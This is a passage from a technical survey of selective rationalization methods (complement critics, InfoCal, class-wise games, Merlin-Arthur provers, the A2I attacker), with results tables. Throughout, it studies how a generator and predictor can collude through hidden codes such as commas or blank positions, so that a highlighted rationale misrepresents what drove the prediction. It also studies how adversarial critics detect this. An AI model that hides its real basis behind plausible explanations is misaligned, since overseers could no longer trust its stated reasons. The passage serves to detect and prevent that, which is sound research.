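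Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, use both kinds of control. Their system diagnoses conditions such as seizures from EEG, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. One set of gates weights the time segments, another weights the electrodes, and the classifier receives only a noisy summary of the weighted signal. A sparsity penalty limits how much evidence enters the summary, and a separate KL penalty limits how many nats of it reach the classifier. They keep the penalties separate because a gate that applied the same faint pattern to every recording would satisfy the sparsity penalty without selecting anything specific to the patient. The sparse prior for text has the same weakness, since the mask it penalizes least gives every sentence of every review the same probability. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty caps the information about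 the recording that can influence the prediction. The cap holds only during training, because they switch the noise off for diagnosis. They also don't treat the bottleneck as sufficient, and test the gates afterwards by overriding them and measuring the effect on accuracy.

The other half of the objective, the reward for information about the label, can reward accidental correlations as well as real ones. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, study this problem in models that match images with captions, where a bottleneck method explains the match by selecting parts of the image. They show that the label term splits into contributions from correctly paired examples, mismatched examples, and the mixture of the two. Because the method maximises the sum of all three, it highlights part of an image even when the caption describes something else. They add a network that estimates how reliable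 each pair is and weakens the label term for doubtful ones, which suppresses the highlights on completely mismatched pairs.

Text rationales have the same problem when the evidence is missing. The articles in Evidence Inference are too long for BERT, so Paranjape and colleagues first cut each one down to the passage most similar to the question. Only 51.8% of those passages contained any of the evidence annotators had marked. For the others, the generator still returned the top fifth of the sentences as the rationale.

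## The view that a critic must check what was left out

A length limit or an information bottleneck acts on the words that the generator selects, and the predictor receives only those words. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the words left out, so the generator can reach a low loss with a short, predictive selection that omits most of the evidence. Two groups of researchers independently concluded, for different reasons, that training needs a critic that reads the rest of the text.

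Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, started from the needs of people who moderate online comments. If a comment contains three insults, one may be enough to classify it as a personal attack. But a moderator shown only that insult sees only part of what is wrong with the comment, and a poster given only that insult as the reason for removal may conclude that the other two were acceptable.

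In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues sought a remedy for degeneration, which leaves the real evidence in the complement. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds that maximising mutual information also fails to prevent degeneration if the generator and predictor already have certain biases, for example from pretraining.

### Three networks and a margin

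The critic in Yu and colleagues' game is a "complement predictor". It receives the text with the selected words replaced by zeros and is trained to predict the label. The generator is trained to make the predictor succeed and the critic fail.

Let L_pred be the predictor's average cross-entropy on the rationale and L_comp the critic's average cross-entropy on the complement. The generator minimises

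L_pred + λ₁ × max(L_pred − L_comp + h, 0) + λ₂ × max(words − s, 0) + λ₃ × max(breaks − c, 0)

where s and c are the limits on selected words and breaks. (The paper uses one symbol for both the critic's loss and the penalty on breaks.) Without the λ₁ term, this is the two-network scheme with limits on length in place of a price per word.

The λ₁ term is a margin loss that is zero when the critic's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h, and grows as the gap shrinks. With two equally common classes, a text that always determines the label, and h = 0.5 bits, a rationale that contains all the evidence gives L_pred = 0 and L_comp = 1, so the margin loss is zero. The first-word/last-word code also gives L_pred = 0, but its L_comp is close to 0, so the margin loss is about 0.5. The two selections are indistinguishable by their predictions in the two-network scheme, but the critic adds a penalty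 of about 0.5λ₁ to the code.

An unfinished draft of the paper, *A Game-Theoretic and Introspective Framework for Interpreting Neural Predictions* (2019), gives the order of updates:

1. With the generator fixed, the predictor and the critic each take a gradient step that lowers their own cross-entropy.
2. With the predictor and the critic fixed, the generator takes a step that lowers its combined loss.

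The order of updates matters because an untrained critic predicts badly from any complement, even one full of evidence. Updating the critic first lets it adapt to the generator's current selections. But a single step may not be enough, and the generator is then rewarded even though the complement still contains evidence that a better critic would find.

Yu and colleagues train the generator with REINFORCE. They replace the two cross-entropies in its reward with accuracies, which keeps the reward bounded and training stable. The substitution loses some information. If the critic's confidence in the correct label rises from 60% to 90%, its cross-entropy falls by more than half, while its accuracy stays the same.

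### What the theorem guarantees

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, a generator whose selections are sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of the combined loss. The proof goes term by term. If the predictor and the critic are flexible enough, their lowest losses are H(Y|R) and H(Y|C). H(Y|R) can't be lower than H(Y|X), and equals it exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The margin loss is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the terms for the two limits are zero exactly when it is compact. A generator that meets all three conditions minimizes every term, so no other generator can have a lower total loss.

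If at least one such generator exists, the converse also holds. Every global optimum must meet the conditions, because failing one would raise a term and no other term could offset the increase.

But such a generator may not exist. If a review makes six separate complaints and s allows four words, some evidence has to stay in the complement. The optimum then depends on the weights. Suppose the best genuine phrase within the limit gives the predictor a loss of 0.47 bits and the critic a loss of 0.6 bits. With h = 0.5, the generator's loss is 0.47 + 0.37λ₁. The first-word/last-word code has a loss of 0.5λ₁, which is lower unless λ₁ exceeds about 3.6.

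The theorem also describes only the lowest point of the loss, with a perfect predictor and a perfect critic. In training, the networks alternate small steps on estimated gradients and may never reach that point. Experiments have to show whether they come close.

### Evidence plus a code

A selection can meet all three conditions and still contain a code, because the critic only stops the generator from replacing the evidence with one. Suppose a generator selects the real evidence from every review and adds one comma if the label is negative or one full stop if it is positive. The rationale is sufficient, and it is compact if the limit leaves room for one more word. The complement lacks the evidence but still contains plenty of commas and full stops, so it gives the critic little information about the label. This generator is a global optimum by Theorem 1, yet the predictor could ignore the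 evidence and classify from the punctuation mark. A reader who saw the evidence highlighted would then be wrong about what the predictor used.

Codes based on position are easier to catch, because the zeros in the complement show where the selected words were. If the generator adds the first word for one class and the last word for the other, the critic can predict the label from which end of the text is blank.

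Carton and colleagues noticed that the same zeros can make a good selection look bad. In their task, the generator should highlight personal attacks and select nothing from harmless comments. The critic can then infer from any blank in the complement that the comment was an attack, even if the generator has removed every insult. To prevent this, they train the critic with half of the masks in each batch exchanged. They sort the comments by label and swap masks between comments at opposite ends of the list, so the position of the blanks no longer predicts the label and the critic has to look for insults in the remaining words.

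A critic that has learned to ignore the blanks will also miss a code based on where the blanks are, a drawback of this trade-off that they don't discuss. The critic will penalise some honest selections if it can use the mask and accept some dishonest ones if it can't. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) addresses punctuation codes differently, using adversaries that pick their own evidence.

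### A generator that knows the label

Yu and colleagues also changed the generator, which made the problem harder. In the two-network scheme, the generator has to find evidence before any label has been predicted, and they thought this made it hard to train. In their "introspective" generator, an ordinary classifier first predicts a label from the full text. The generator then uses the text and this predicted label to choose the mask.

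Access to the label should help the generator find evidence for the right class, but it also makes cheating easy, because the generator can encode the label it received without first working it out. The label-aware generator produced the selection from the swamp-water review that began with a full stop when it had no critic, and the readable selection when it had one.

The main test used the appearance ratings of full BeerAdvocate reviews. Yu and colleagues turned the ratings into two balanced classes and tuned every system for accuracy, without using the human highlights, which marked about 18% of the words as relevant to appearance. The table gives precision when the generator selects 10% of the words and recall when it selects 20%. A classifier that reads the full text is 87.6% accurate.

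| Generator | Critic | Accuracy at 10% | Precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | No | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | Yes | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Label-aware | No | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Label-aware | Yes | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |

Giving the generator the label raised accuracy by five points and lowered precision by almost eighteen, as one would expect if the generator were passing on the label through irrelevant words. Adding the critic brought precision back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. For the ordinary generator, the critic hardly changed precision but raised recall by about five points, so the rationales covered more of the relevant passage. The label-aware generator with a critic still agrees slightly less with the human marks than the original 2016 method does, but it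 is four points more accurate at 10%.

These overlap scores can't rule out a code, since even a comma counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. Yu and colleagues therefore ran two harder tests that measured how well the label could be predicted from the complement. One used only the sentences about appearance, with rationales averaging eight words. The other used SemEval 2010 Task 8, in which the model must assign the relation between two marked words in a sentence to one of 19 classes. For the systems without a critic, they trained a separate network on the complements afterwards.

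| Selection | Beer: accuracy from rationale | Beer: accuracy from complement | Relations: accuracy from rationale | Relations: accuracy from complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Lei and colleagues, with critic | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Label-aware | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
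| Label-aware, with critic | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

The label-aware generator trained without a critic shows the clearest sign of using its rationales as a code for the label. On the beer reviews, its rationales are almost as predictive as the full text, but so are the complements, the words left after the rationales are removed. Deleting words at random removes more of the evidence than deleting the rationale does. Adding the critic lowers complement accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%.

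That is still 22 points above the 51.3% for an empty complement, so the rationales are far from comprehensive, though part of the gap may come from the position of the blanks. For the ordinary generator, the critic lowered complement accuracy by only 1.4 points. Most of the critic's measured benefit on the beer reviews came from undoing the damage that label awareness caused.

Yu and colleagues also tested the complements on people. They replaced each rationale with asterisks and asked two evaluators, who did not know which system had produced each text, to guess the sentiment and then say whether the remaining words were sufficient or the answer was "unknown". The guess came first because people who can simply choose "unknown" tend to do so to save time. The evaluators answered "unknown" for 54.0% of the texts from the label-aware generator with a critic and 43.5% of those from the 2016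 method, a statistically significant difference. They guessed the sentiment correctly for 58.0% and 63.5% of the texts, respectively, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

These figures imply that on texts they had called "unknown", the evaluators were right about 51% of the time for the new system and 56% for the old one, so little was left to see in those texts. The test doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the new system also has a label-aware generator. On a sample of 50 texts, the two evaluators agreed on the "unknown" answer 76% of the time.

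A last experiment shows how far training can fall short of the theorem. AskUbuntu is a collection of questions about the Ubuntu operating system, and the task is to find earlier questions that resemble a new one. With 20% of the words selected, adding the critic raised the ordinary generator's score (mean average precision, out of 100) from 43.6 to 48.6 but lowered the complement's score only from 47.8 to 46.1. For the label-aware generator with a critic, the rationale and complement scored almost the same, at 48.6 and 48.4. Yu and colleagues point out that these questions contain many informative words, more than a generator can easily collect. They also had to train in stages, first a classifier on the full text, then the generator with that classifier fixed, and then everything together. The best score often came soon after the last stage began, before the generator had learned much from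 the critic.

### What lengthens a rationale and what shortens it

The complement critic trains the generator to include more of the evidence in the rationale. The length limit, or a bottleneck if there is one, reduces the number of words. The predictor's loss also leads the generator to add words, but only until the predictor can classify well.

If the generator selects only "pretty gross" from the swamp-water review, the critic can still predict the label from "like swamp water" and "no lacing", so selecting those phrases too lowers the margin loss. Suppose that adding "no lacing" raises the critic's loss by 0.2 bits. This lowers the generator's loss by 0.2λ₁, but if the generator has already reached the word limit, the two extra words raise its loss by 2λ₂. In that case, it adds the phrase only if λ₁ is more than ten times λ₂. Once the critic's loss exceeds the predictor's by h, the margin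 loss is zero and no longer pushes the generator to add evidence.

Carton and colleagues use a critic without such a stopping point. Their generator minimises the prediction error plus the usual penalties on length and breaks, plus

(critic's output for the complement − critic's output for a blank text)²

This term vanishes only when the complement gives the critic no information. They note that it rarely conflicts with the prediction error, since extra words almost never hurt the predictor, so only the length penalty really counteracts it. Their tuning supports this, as the best penalty per word was 0.0006 without the critic and 0.0015 with it. The critic favors adding words to the rationale, so a larger penalty was needed to keep rationales at a useful length.

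They trained on roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments and had 40 students highlight the attacks in 1,089 of them. They also lowered the predictor's output for an empty rationale from its default of about 0.5, halfway between attack and no attack, to 0.05, because a comment without visible insults is probably harmless. The scores compare the rationales with the students' majority vote, word by word.

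| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| With the new default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With the new default and the critic | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The critic raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision, and all three systems classified 95% of comments correctly. The new default, a much simpler change, improved F1 slightly more than the critic did.

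Carton and colleagues had expected lower recall without the critic, because a generator penalized for every word it selects should stop after one insult. To see why recall was higher, they removed the highlighted phrases one at a time. In 65% of cases, the system's loss fell without the phrase, so the generator had selected more than it needed. In the other 35%, the loss rose sharply. They think the generator selects extra phrases because it can't determine in advance which ones the predictor will need. With the critic, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47%.

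Yu and colleagues credit Carton and colleagues with independently developing a similar three-player design, and explain that they developed their own to address degeneration. They expected codes to be a smaller problem for Carton and colleagues, whose model gets more detailed feedback because it predicts a score rather than a class.

Requiring a rationale to include everything predictive also brings in words that aren't evidence. In one sentence from the relation task, someone worked for a software company to pay off college loans, and the label is that the company produces the software. The 2016 method selected "a software company to". The label-aware generator with a critic selected "working for a software company" and also "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that the dataset is biased, with irrelevant words that happen to correlate with the label. The critic penalises any such word left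 in the complement, so a comprehensive rationale has to include it.

A system can also collect more evidence without a critic. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) argue that one selection is rarely a complete explanation, since a drinker may weigh the look of a beer against its taste. Their system selects several fixed-length passages from each review, and the loss penalises passages that overlap or resemble each other. It scores each passage separately and adds the scores, so a reader can see how much each one contributed. They report better predictions and explanations than both of Yu and colleagues' three-player systems, which they retrained for comparison. The penalties spread the selection out but don't test whether anything important is missing, and Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that nothing stops the system from using accidental correlations.

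### Comparing the rationale with a model that reads everything

A critic can also compare the rationale with the full text instead of searching the complement. Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Learning from the Best*, begin with a theft case. Given the facts without the words "he stole a VIVO X9", a predictor assigns theft a probability of 0.64, but it would assign 0.99 given the full evidence. The low probability shows that the rationale as a whole is weak, but not what is missing. Their method, InfoCal (for "information calibration"), is meant to give the generator a more detailed signal. Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration*, extend the experiments.

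InfoCal trains these parts together:

- The generator and the predictor work as in the two-network scheme. Just before its final layer, the predictor turns the rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read.
- A guide model reads the full text, produces a vector of the same kind, and predicts the label from it through the same final layer.
- A discriminator receives one vector at a time and learns to output 1 for the guide's vectors and 0 for the predictor's. This is the critic, and its reward is telling the two apart. The generator and the predictor get a lower loss when it mistakes their vector for the guide's.

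If the rationale omits the theft, the predictor's vector should lack information that the guide's vectors contain, and the discriminator can learn to detect the difference. Its gradient then provides information about each number in the vector, which is more than a single probability provides.

In InfoCal, the discriminator lengthens the rationale, and two bottlenecks counteract this. The first is a penalty on the mask, of the same form as the sparse prior of Paranjape and colleagues, which shortens the rationale. For the beer reviews, the prior selects each word with probability 0.001, so selecting a word with certainty adds ln 999 = 6.9 nats to the penalty compared with omitting it. The penalty has a weight of 0.0003, so this comes to about 0.002 per word. The second bottleneck limits what the guide's vector retains about the text, and therefore how much the discriminator can lengthen the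 rationale. Without it, the vector could summarise everything in the review, and a rationale would have to be very long to match it.

A further term makes the rationale fluent. The usual penalty on breaks treats all neighbouring words alike, so it favours keeping ". He" together as much as "He stole". Sha and colleagues use a language model, a network that estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. The term is

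−Σ mᵢ₋₁ × log p(mᵢxᵢ | earlier words)

where mᵢ is the mask entry for word xᵢ. It applies only after a selected word. Their language model gives a zeroed word a probability of exactly one half, so stopping after a selected word always costs ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Continuing costs less than that if the next word is a likely one and more if it is unlikely. The generator thus has a reason to finish a common phrase and little reason to run on into an odd one.

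The beer results below come from the two papers. Each system selects about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Each cell gives recall, then F1.

| Version | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | 65.1 / 78.3 | 31.5 / 47.5 | 48.6 / 63.1 |
| Sparse prior | 54.6 / 68.3 | 34.5 / 50.0 | 49.2 / 62.1 |
| InfoCal | 73.2 / 84.0 | 45.6 / 61.7 | 59.8 / 71.7 |
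| InfoCal without guide and discriminator | 67.8 / 79.9 | 34.5 / 50.5 | 51.2 / 65.2 |
| InfoCal comparing only the two losses | 53.5 / 68.9 | 35.7 / 51.6 | 39.5 / 54.1 |
| InfoCal without the language model | 54.9 / 65.0 | 32.3 / 47.1 | 47.4 / 60.4 |
| InfoCal with Bastings and colleagues' penalty on breaks | 71.7 / 82.8 | 42.3 / 58.5 | 56.9 / 69.5 |

Removing the guide and the discriminator lowers recall by 5 to 11 points, which fits the idea that they help add missing evidence. Comparing the two models' internal vectors works much better than comparing how well they predict. On appearance and palate, a guide that supplies only its loss is worse than no guide. The language model matters more than the guide or the discriminator, but an ordinary penalty on breaks recovers nearly all of its benefit, so most of that benefit comes from keeping words together.

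The size of the recall gains is puzzling. Recall divided by precision equals the number of selected words divided by the number of marked words. On smell, InfoCal and the method of Bastings and colleagues both select 7% of the words, with precision of 95.6% and 96.8%. Their recall should therefore be almost the same if it is counted over all reviews together, but the reported figures are 45.6% and 31.5%. Averaging the scores review by review might explain some of the difference. Sha and colleagues also stopped training at the point with the best recall above a minimum precision, and for InfoCal they set that minimum two points below the previous best. The ablations are probably a better guide than the comparison with other methods, though the same puzzle affects them.

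On Chinese criminal cases, the guide made little difference to accuracy. In the smaller of two collections, InfoCal predicted the correct charge in 84.9% of cases using 14% of the words, compared with 84.5% without the guide and discriminator. A version given the full text reached 85.0%. Six students rated rationales for 300 cases per task on a scale from 1 to 5. For charges, they gave InfoCal's rationales 3.89 for completeness, compared with 3.26 for the method of Bastings and colleagues and 2.35 for that of Lei and colleagues. They didn't rate the version without a guide, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the gain came from the discriminator and how much from the more fluent phrases.

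Sha and colleagues later also tested InfoCal on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts with human highlights. InfoCal's token F1 was 0.493, barely above the sparse prior's 0.486. Intersection-over-union F1 rose more, from 0.145 to 0.206, so InfoCal recovered more whole passages. It also did better on ERASER's comprehensiveness score, which measures how far the prediction drops without the rationale.

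The discriminator is a weaker check on codes than a complement critic. It receives neither the words the generator left out nor the text a vector came from, so it can learn whether the predictor's vectors look like guide vectors in general, but not whether the two vectors for one review agree. Only the prediction losses tie each vector to the right label. The generator reads the full text, so it could select a comma to signal the label, and the predictor could turn that comma into a vector that the discriminator can't distinguish from the guide's. Sha and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the explanations are faithful, and they advise against using the system for real legal judgments.

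## The view that rival selections must be tried against the predictor

A critic that reads the unselected text can't catch a generator that selects the real evidence but also selects a comma for negative reviews or a full stop for positive ones. Positive reviews contain commas too, so an opponent could expose this code by selecting a comma from a positive review and leading the predictor to output "negative". The opponent would have much more trouble finding "pretty gross" in a review that praises a beer's looks. On this view, a selection counts as evidence for a label only if an opponent can't make an equally convincing selection from a text with a different label.

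The critic is therefore a second selector. It reads the whole text, and training rewards it when the judge accepts its selection as evidence for a wrong label. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a game for text. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game to derive a lower bound on how informative the selections are. Liu and colleagues added an attacker to the two-network scheme and called the method Attack to Inspection and Instruction (A2I).

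| Design | Helpful selector | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise game | A factual generator for each class selects from texts with that label, and gains when the judge takes its selection as factual | A counterfactual generator for the same class selects from texts with another label, and gains from the same verdict | A discriminator for each class gains by telling the two generators apart |
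| Merlin-Arthur | Merlin gains when Arthur outputs the right class | Morgana gains when Arthur outputs a wrong class | Arthur gains by outputting the right class for Merlin's selections, and the right class or "Don't know" for Morgana's |
| A2I | The generator gains when the predictor outputs the right label | The attacker gains when the predictor outputs a wrong label | The predictor gains by outputting the right label for the generator's selections and equal probabilities for the attacker's |

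### A discriminator for each class

In the negative half of Chang and colleagues' game, the factual generator selects words from negative reviews and the counterfactual generator selects words from positive ones. The discriminator receives one selection at a time and outputs d, the probability that it came from the factual generator. It minimises

−p(negative) × E[log d(factual selection)] − p(positive) × E[log(1 − d(counterfactual selection))]

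Both generators train to raise d, within the usual limits on length and breaks. Three more players do the same for the positive class.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, 95% of the reviews in each contain a comma, and "gross" occurs in 30% of negative reviews but only 2% of positive ones. If the factual generator selects commas, the counterfactual generator can select them just as often, and the discriminator can do no better than d = 0.5. If the factual generator selects "gross", the counterfactual generator can do the same in only 2% of positive reviews. The best discriminator then outputs 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02) = 0.94 for "gross" and 0.70/(0.70 + 0.98) = 0.42 for an empty selection. The factual generator's average reward is 0.57, so selecting the real evidence earns more than selecting commas, even though most negative reviews don't contain "gross".

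Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this under the simplifying assumptions that words occur independently of each other within a class and that the generators select each word independently. The best counterfactual generator selects each word as often as the factual one does, or as often as its own texts allow, if that is less. Under a tight length limit, the best factual generator then selects only words that are more common in its own class, choosing them to maximise that class's part of the mutual information between the selection and the label.

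The same proof covers a generator that adds a comma to real evidence. The comma doesn't change the reward, because the opponent can match it. But it takes up space that an informative word could fill, so the length limit removes it.

Words in real text are not independent, so a selector can turn "not bad" into criticism by leaving out "not". Chang and colleagues warned their human evaluators about this trick. Wäldchen and colleagues also object that the theorem doesn't show how informative the selections are when the networks play imperfectly.

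At test time the label is unknown, so the system runs the factual generators for both classes and returns a rationale for each. Chang and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with separate lists of pros and cons, which served as annotations. With about 20% of the words selected, the rationales for the true label had an F1 of 43.6 on books and 46.4 on electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the two-network scheme and 39.8 and 38.8 for generators trained against a fixed full-text classifier.

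On beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the game scored higher than the two-network scheme on appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5) but did much worse on smell (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues point out that annotators often marked both praise and criticism of the smell, whereas a class-wise rationale includes only one side. For every method, they report the best test result among several settings near the target length, so the small gaps are weak evidence.

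### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues base their game on the Merlin-Arthur protocol from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur. Their game also has a deceptive prover, Morgana. Merlin and Morgana each select a small part of the input, such as a few pixels. Arthur, the classifier, receives one selection at a time without knowing who made it, and outputs a class or "Don't know". The losses are

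Merlin's loss = −log p(right class | Merlin's selection)

Morgana's loss = −log [p(right class) + p("Don't know") | Morgana's selection]

Arthur's loss = (1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss

Merlin minimises its loss, while Morgana maximises the loss named after it. The weight γ sets how much Arthur's training emphasises resisting Morgana.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the game with photographs of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can then select the sky from a boat photograph, and Arthur outputs "island". Training teaches Arthur to output "Don't know" for both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select the boat itself. Without the "Don't know" option, Arthur would have to name a class for a patch of sky. His answer would be wrong for one of the two kinds of photograph,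 and Morgana could always exploit that.

The opponent can also expose a code in which the selector signals the label by leaving a feature out. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that a jointly trained selector and predictor can reach a lower loss by leaking information than by selecting the relevant feature every time. Suppose a diagnosis depends on whether blood pressure is normal or high, and 70% of patients have normal readings. The selector can show the reading only when it is high, and the predictor can treat a missing reading as normal. The explanation then omits the relevant feature for 70% of patients. Morgana could hide a high reading too, so Arthur would have to learn to output "Don't know" when the reading is missing.

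Arthur must also judge each selection separately. In a debate, the judge receives both sides' selections at once, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct data for which this arrangement fails. Every input has two features, and each feature also occurs in one input of the opposite class, so neither feature alone carries information about the class. But the two together identify the input, and Merlin and Arthur have a strategy that gives the right class whatever Morgana selects.

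### The bound

The bound concerns a quantity called precision. For a feature that Merlin selects from a boat photograph, precision is the share of boats among all photographs that contain the feature, whether or not Merlin would select it there. With two equally common classes, an average precision of p guarantees that the selections carry at least this much information about the class:

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p

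A feature with precision p = 0.9 carries 0.53 bits of information. A comma that is equally common in both classes has a precision of 0.5 and therefore carries no information, even if a generator consistently uses it as a code. The measure depends on how features occur in the data, not on how a particular generator selects them.

Researchers usually can't measure precision directly, because a passage long enough to be evidence rarely occurs twice in a dataset. They can measure two error rates on a test set, each taken for the class where it is higher:

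- **Completeness error, ε_c:** how often Arthur fails to output the right class from Merlin's selection.
- **Soundness error, ε_s:** how often Arthur outputs the wrong class from Morgana's selection.

The theorem states that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, and κ is the "asymmetric feature correlation". Suppose ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 1%, and α and B are both 1. If κ = 1, precision is at least 0.94, which guarantees at least 0.67 bits. If κ = 6, the lower bounds are 0.89 and 0.50 bits. If κ = 100, the lower bound on precision is 0.44, which is uninformative because random guessing achieves 0.5.

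The proof relies on Morgana's ability to reuse Merlin's features. If Arthur accepts a feature as evidence for "boat" and an island photograph also contains it, a perfect Morgana will select it and mislead Arthur. Every such photograph adds to the soundness error, so a small error means few island photographs contain any of the features that convince Arthur of "boat".

### Fish and fruit

The bound needs κ because a few photographs can contain many of the features that the two classes share. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a set of 14 images. Class A has six images with one fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. Class B has six images with one of those pieces of fruit each and one image with all six fish. Each individual fish and piece of fruit appears once in each class, so none of them carries information about the class.

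Merlin can nevertheless select a fish for class A and a piece of fruit for class B, and Arthur can classify accordingly. This fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones Morgana can use to mislead Arthur. Both error rates are 1/7, although the precision is 0.5. A complement critic would also detect this code only on those two images.

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how much more concentrated a set of features is in one class than in the other. Each fish appears in the only class B image that has fish, but in just one of the six class A images that have fish. The ratio of 1 to 1/6 gives κ = 6, which makes the lower bound on precision 0.36, below the true value of 0.5. With κ = 1, the bound would be 0.71, which is too high.

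Nobody knows how to compute κ for real data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the largest number of possible selections from one input. For five consecutive words from a 145-word review, that ceiling is 141. If κ were that high, the bound in the earlier example would stay at 0.89 only if Morgana succeeded on at most about one review in 2,350. If the generator may select any set of words, the ceiling grows exponentially. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find and learn feature sets with a high κ even where they exist, but leave the question open.

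### Assumptions and tests

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- There are two classes, and every input has exactly one right label.
- κ is small.
- Morgana finds misleading features about as easily as Merlin finds helpful ones, so α isn't close to zero. This can fail. Merlin might show all the lit pixels in a sparse image, which add up to a set total, while Morgana would have to search a crowded image for pixels with the same total. That search is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.
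- The test set represents the inputs that people care about. Even if it does, with 10,000 test inputs the true error rates could be about 1.5 percentage points above the measured ones at 95% confidence.

The condition on α also limits the method's use in audits. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could run its own Morgana against a company's hiring classifier, but a weak Morgana would make the classifier look sounder than it is.

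They tested the idea on US census records by training Arthur to accept only men, based on a single feature that Merlin selected. They also penalised Merlin for selecting "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin switched to a code, selecting education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to selecting "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin stop, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%. By contrast, the ordinary networks they trained classified sex with over 98% accuracy, even though six post-hoc explanation methods gave the "sex" feature little weight.

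This experiment left out marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues restored them, Merlin avoided "sex" and still reached 71%, mostly by selecting "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, because the feature really is informative. An opponent removes correlations that the selector creates, but not those already in the data.

A second test used pairs of handwritten digits, where small selections recur often enough to measure precision. The bound, calculated by assuming that κ and α are harmless constants, never exceeded the measured precision. It was tight for large selections and loose for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes. These results support the assumption for simple images, but they don't show that it holds for text.

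### From pixels to concepts

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Concept Verifier* that the pixel version scales poorly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Arthur classified only 15.3% of images correctly from Merlin's pixels. Its soundness was 96.3%, but soundness means little on its own, since a classifier that always outputs "Don't know" would score 100%.

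In this version, a pretrained model first scores each image against a vocabulary of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts. Accuracy rose to 83.3%, slightly above the 81.5% of an ordinary image classifier. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 67.0%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary classifier. Soundness was above 99.9% on both datasets.

Turan and colleagues extend the bound to many classes by treating each class in turn as "this class or any other". They acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and that precision can't be measured either because the selected concept scores rarely recur exactly. They therefore use the theory to motivate the method and don't calculate the bound in their experiments.

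They also tested images in which a feature such as a grey cube predicted the class during training but not at test time. When every training image had this shortcut, the game scored 94.2% on three classes, slightly below the 95.0% of a similar network without an opponent, but 92.2% on seven classes, above that network's 90.7%. Adding 105 images without the shortcut raised the game's scores to 97.1% and 94.7%, compared with 94.8% and 92.7% for the other network. The game thus seems to benefit from a little clean data, but it can't identify a shortcut that holds throughout the training set.

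*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) gives the role of Arthur to a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Merlin supplies helpful evidence, and Morgana adds misleading context.

### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues keep the generator and predictor of the two-network scheme. Their attacker selects words from the same text as the generator, but tries to make the predictor output the wrong label. For two equally common classes, the losses are

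attacker's loss = −log p(wrong label | attacker's selection)

predictor's loss = −log p(true label | rationale) − ½ log p(positive | attacker's selection) − ½ log p(negative | attacker's selection)

The generator trains only on the first term of the predictor's loss. The last two terms, which Liu and colleagues call the "instruction", are lowest when the predictor gives each label a probability of one half. With more than two classes, the attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong class, and the instruction's target is an equal probability for every class. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the generator and predictor.

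In their toy example, the generator selects a full stop from positive reviews but not from negative ones, and the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive". Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker selects a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor outputs "positive".
2. The instruction trains the predictor to give 50% to each label for that full stop.
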